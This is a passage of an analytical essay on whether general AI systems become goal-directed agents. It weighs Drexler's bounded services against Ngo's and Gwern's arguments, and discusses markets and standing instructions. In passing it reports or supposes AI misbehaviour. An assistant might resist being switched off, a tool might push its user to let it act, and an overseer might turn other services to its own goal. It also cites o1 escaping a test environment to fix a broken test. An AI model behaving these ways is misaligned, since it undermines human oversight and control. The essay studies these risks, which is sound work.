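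The two descriptions can also predict different behavior. An assistant that tries to complete as many instructions as possible over its lifetime has a reason to steer people toward easy requests and to avoid being switched off, but one that works on the present request and then stops has no reason to influence the next. Researchers could tell them apart by checking whether the assistant ever does a worse job on one request to make later ones easier.

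Some designs deliberately include a standing goal of this kind. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the machine's goal in every task is to give a person what that person wants, which it has to learn by watching and asking. Shah places such systems somewhere between goal-directed and non-goal-directed ones, because a goal drives their actions but comes from someone else.

#### Pressure from inconsistency

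The pressure toward coherence that Grace and AI Impacts describe might merge many goals into one over time. If one resident keeps asking a robot to open the window and another keeps asking it to close it, the robot could spend the afternoon opening and closing the window if it obeys each request in turn.

The waste gives the residents a reason to change something, but it gives the robot a reason only if the robot already cares about the afternoon as a whole. The residents could fix the problem with a small rule, such as letting each request about the window stand for an hour. This rule would settle one conflict without ranking everything else they might ask for. More conflicts would require more rules, and enough rules might begin to resemble a single scale of priorities, but the breadth of the robot's competence alone doesn't determine how closely they would resemble one.

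Whether the controller is goal-directed is partly up to developers. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that they don't need to build systems with long-term goals that people would be happy to see pursued with extreme force, and that somewhat alien motivations are less worrying if developers aim for something less ambitious.

### Many services or a single agent

Drexler's report is the most detailed account of how bounded tasks could add up to general ability. In this account, a service delivers a particular result using limited resources and time. Translating a text is a service, even if it takes an understanding of history and engineering. According to Shah's summary of the report, the collection is comprehensive because creating new services is itself a service. When a request matches nothing available, that service trains a new system or combines existing ones.

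Drexler gives several reasons why such a collection need not turn into one agent with one goal. Optimizing a system for a narrow task tends to remove other abilities, as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Learning any number of bounded tasks doesn't by itself produce the kind of life goals people have. There is also no standard way to add up the preferences of several agents. One service can propose a plan while another looks for flaws in it, and a customer can consult either separately. Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a single general agent, and that harmful agents could emerge from a collection without anyone intending it.

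Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, replies with, in effect, the relocation argument. Combining services to perform well at new tasks requires a broad understanding of the world, so someone will train an overseer to do it. The overseer would have to carry out and monitor long plans, which makes it hard to confine its training to short, separate episodes. If the overseer had its own goal, it could use all the other services to achieve that goal. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case they disagree about how well an overseer built that way would perform.

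Ngo expects a collection of separate services to perform badly. Writing a critique of Drexler's ideas meant keeping an overall impression of them in mind and revising it throughout, and Ngo can't see how the services would share that work. Ngo also thinks services that rely on the same abilities would be more efficient as one system. Shah partly agrees. In vision and language, systems trained as a whole had outperformed systems that people assembled from parts, so Shah expects a single agent, once someone can build it, to do better than a collection of services at most tasks.

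#### How the predictions have held up

Later developments partly support both sides. In a later essay, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo begins by observing that AI has met several grand challenges, such as chess, with much less generality than people had thought necessary. That fits Drexler's picture of narrow systems with impressive abilities. But a single language model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions, so these abilities have merged much as Ngo and Shah expected.

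After the release of GPT-4, Drexler acknowledged that language models had weakened the case for separate systems and that general agents might be easier to build than his report had suggested. He also noted that people were still using these general models for distinct services with bounded tasks.

Putting several abilities in one network doesn't merge the goals people use it for. Voyager's critic ran on the same network that wrote the programs, but the critic didn't have the goal of making them succeed.

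Recent systems in which language models direct other systems, or one another, also fit the steps of the relocation argument better than its conclusion. The home robot Pixel's planner responds to the outcome of each skill, but it gets a new goal with each request. The four Gemini agents that beat Minecraft pursued a single goal for more than 27 hours. Bounded services don't usually work on anything for that long, so the run gives some support to Ngo's view of what an overseer needs. But people gave the agents that goal, and because it was the only one in the run, the run doesn't show how readily they would have dropped it for another.

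### Competition between tools and agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern predicts that systems confined to giving advice will lose out to systems that act. One reason is that waiting for human approval limits speed. If approval takes up half of a trading system's decision time, making the rest of the system infinitely fast only doubles its speed. Another reason is that people eventually stop improving the decisions. In chess tournaments for teams of people and programs, the people originally chose most of the moves. Later they picked from the program's suggestions, and eventually they lost games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

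Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning, because the system can choose which information to collect. AlphaGo learned to play at a professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but it surpassed people only after it began playing against itself. An agent can always choose only to give advice, so in principle it can do anything an advisory tool can.

Tools may also recommend the change themselves. *Tools want to become agents* observes that a system that has to find the best plan will consider every resource its user has, and the most capable of these may be the system itself. Its best plan could then be for the user to let it act.

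Commercial development has largely gone the way Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of AI, notes that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their customers want them. It adds that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The model found an unexpected route to its goal, which is good evidence of goal-directed behavior, although the goal itself came from the test.

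Competition therefore gives people a strong reason to build controllers that choose by expected outcomes and act without asking permission at each step, but less reason to give those controllers one lasting objective. A driverless taxi, which replaces both the navigation app and the driver, is as autonomous as Gwern's argument requires, but passengers still want it to go where they tell it.

### Who sets the goals

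If a controller gets its goals from elsewhere, the relocation argument can apply again to whatever sets those goals, which may have to pursue a goal of its own.

During learning, the goals may come from a curriculum. Voyager's curriculum had a broad "ultimate goal", while DIAYN chose skills at random without one. In both cases, researchers decided how to choose the tasks, so their purposes are the next possible source of the goals to consider.

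In everyday use, the goals usually come from a user. Someone may ask for coffee, then help with a tax form, then a game of chess, with no single aim that explains all three. A system that serves thousands of people receives requests that no single aim could explain, since some of its users are competing for the same job or suing each other. Shah remarks in the discussion below his essay that even the goal of a strongly goal-directed AI has to come from somewhere, which means from people. The regress then ends with people, who may not have a unifying objective either.

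#### Markets

A tool may serve its company's need for revenue as well as its user's goals. Google Maps has long been a standard example of a tool without a goal. Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of AI tools, pointed out that it scores possible routes, displays the best one and has no reason to trick anybody. Gwern replies that Google is doubtless always testing different versions on its users to increase use of the service. Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and data on the traffic flow back into the system. Gwern concludes that Google Maps is a "secret agent" with a hidden goal involving traffic and advertising revenue.

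Karnofsky and Gwern are describing different parts of the same arrangement. The program compares routes to the station by distance and likely delay and need not consider advertising revenue, though revenue may well decide which version of the program the company keeps. What training rewards differs in the same way from what a trained controller pursues, except that here a market takes the place of the training algorithm.

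An aim used to choose between versions of a system can also come to guide the system's own choices. According to Gwern, YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a person would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning, which takes account of the later effects of each recommendation. The lead author called it the largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the system could lead users toward a different state instead of offering them what they already knew. The aim that had influenced the choice between versions of the software now also influenced the choice between videos.

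#### Standing instructions

The regress can also end inside the system. Ngo describes a company whose chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on the way another AI carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and may combine the two AIs and tell them to "maximise shareholder value". The combined system derives all its tasks from that one objective, so no user has to set the next one. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

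Such a system would confirm the relocation argument's conclusion because somebody gave it an instruction with no end point and stopped giving it others, not because of its breadth. The same collection of services had worked under the chief executive, who could redirect it from week to week.
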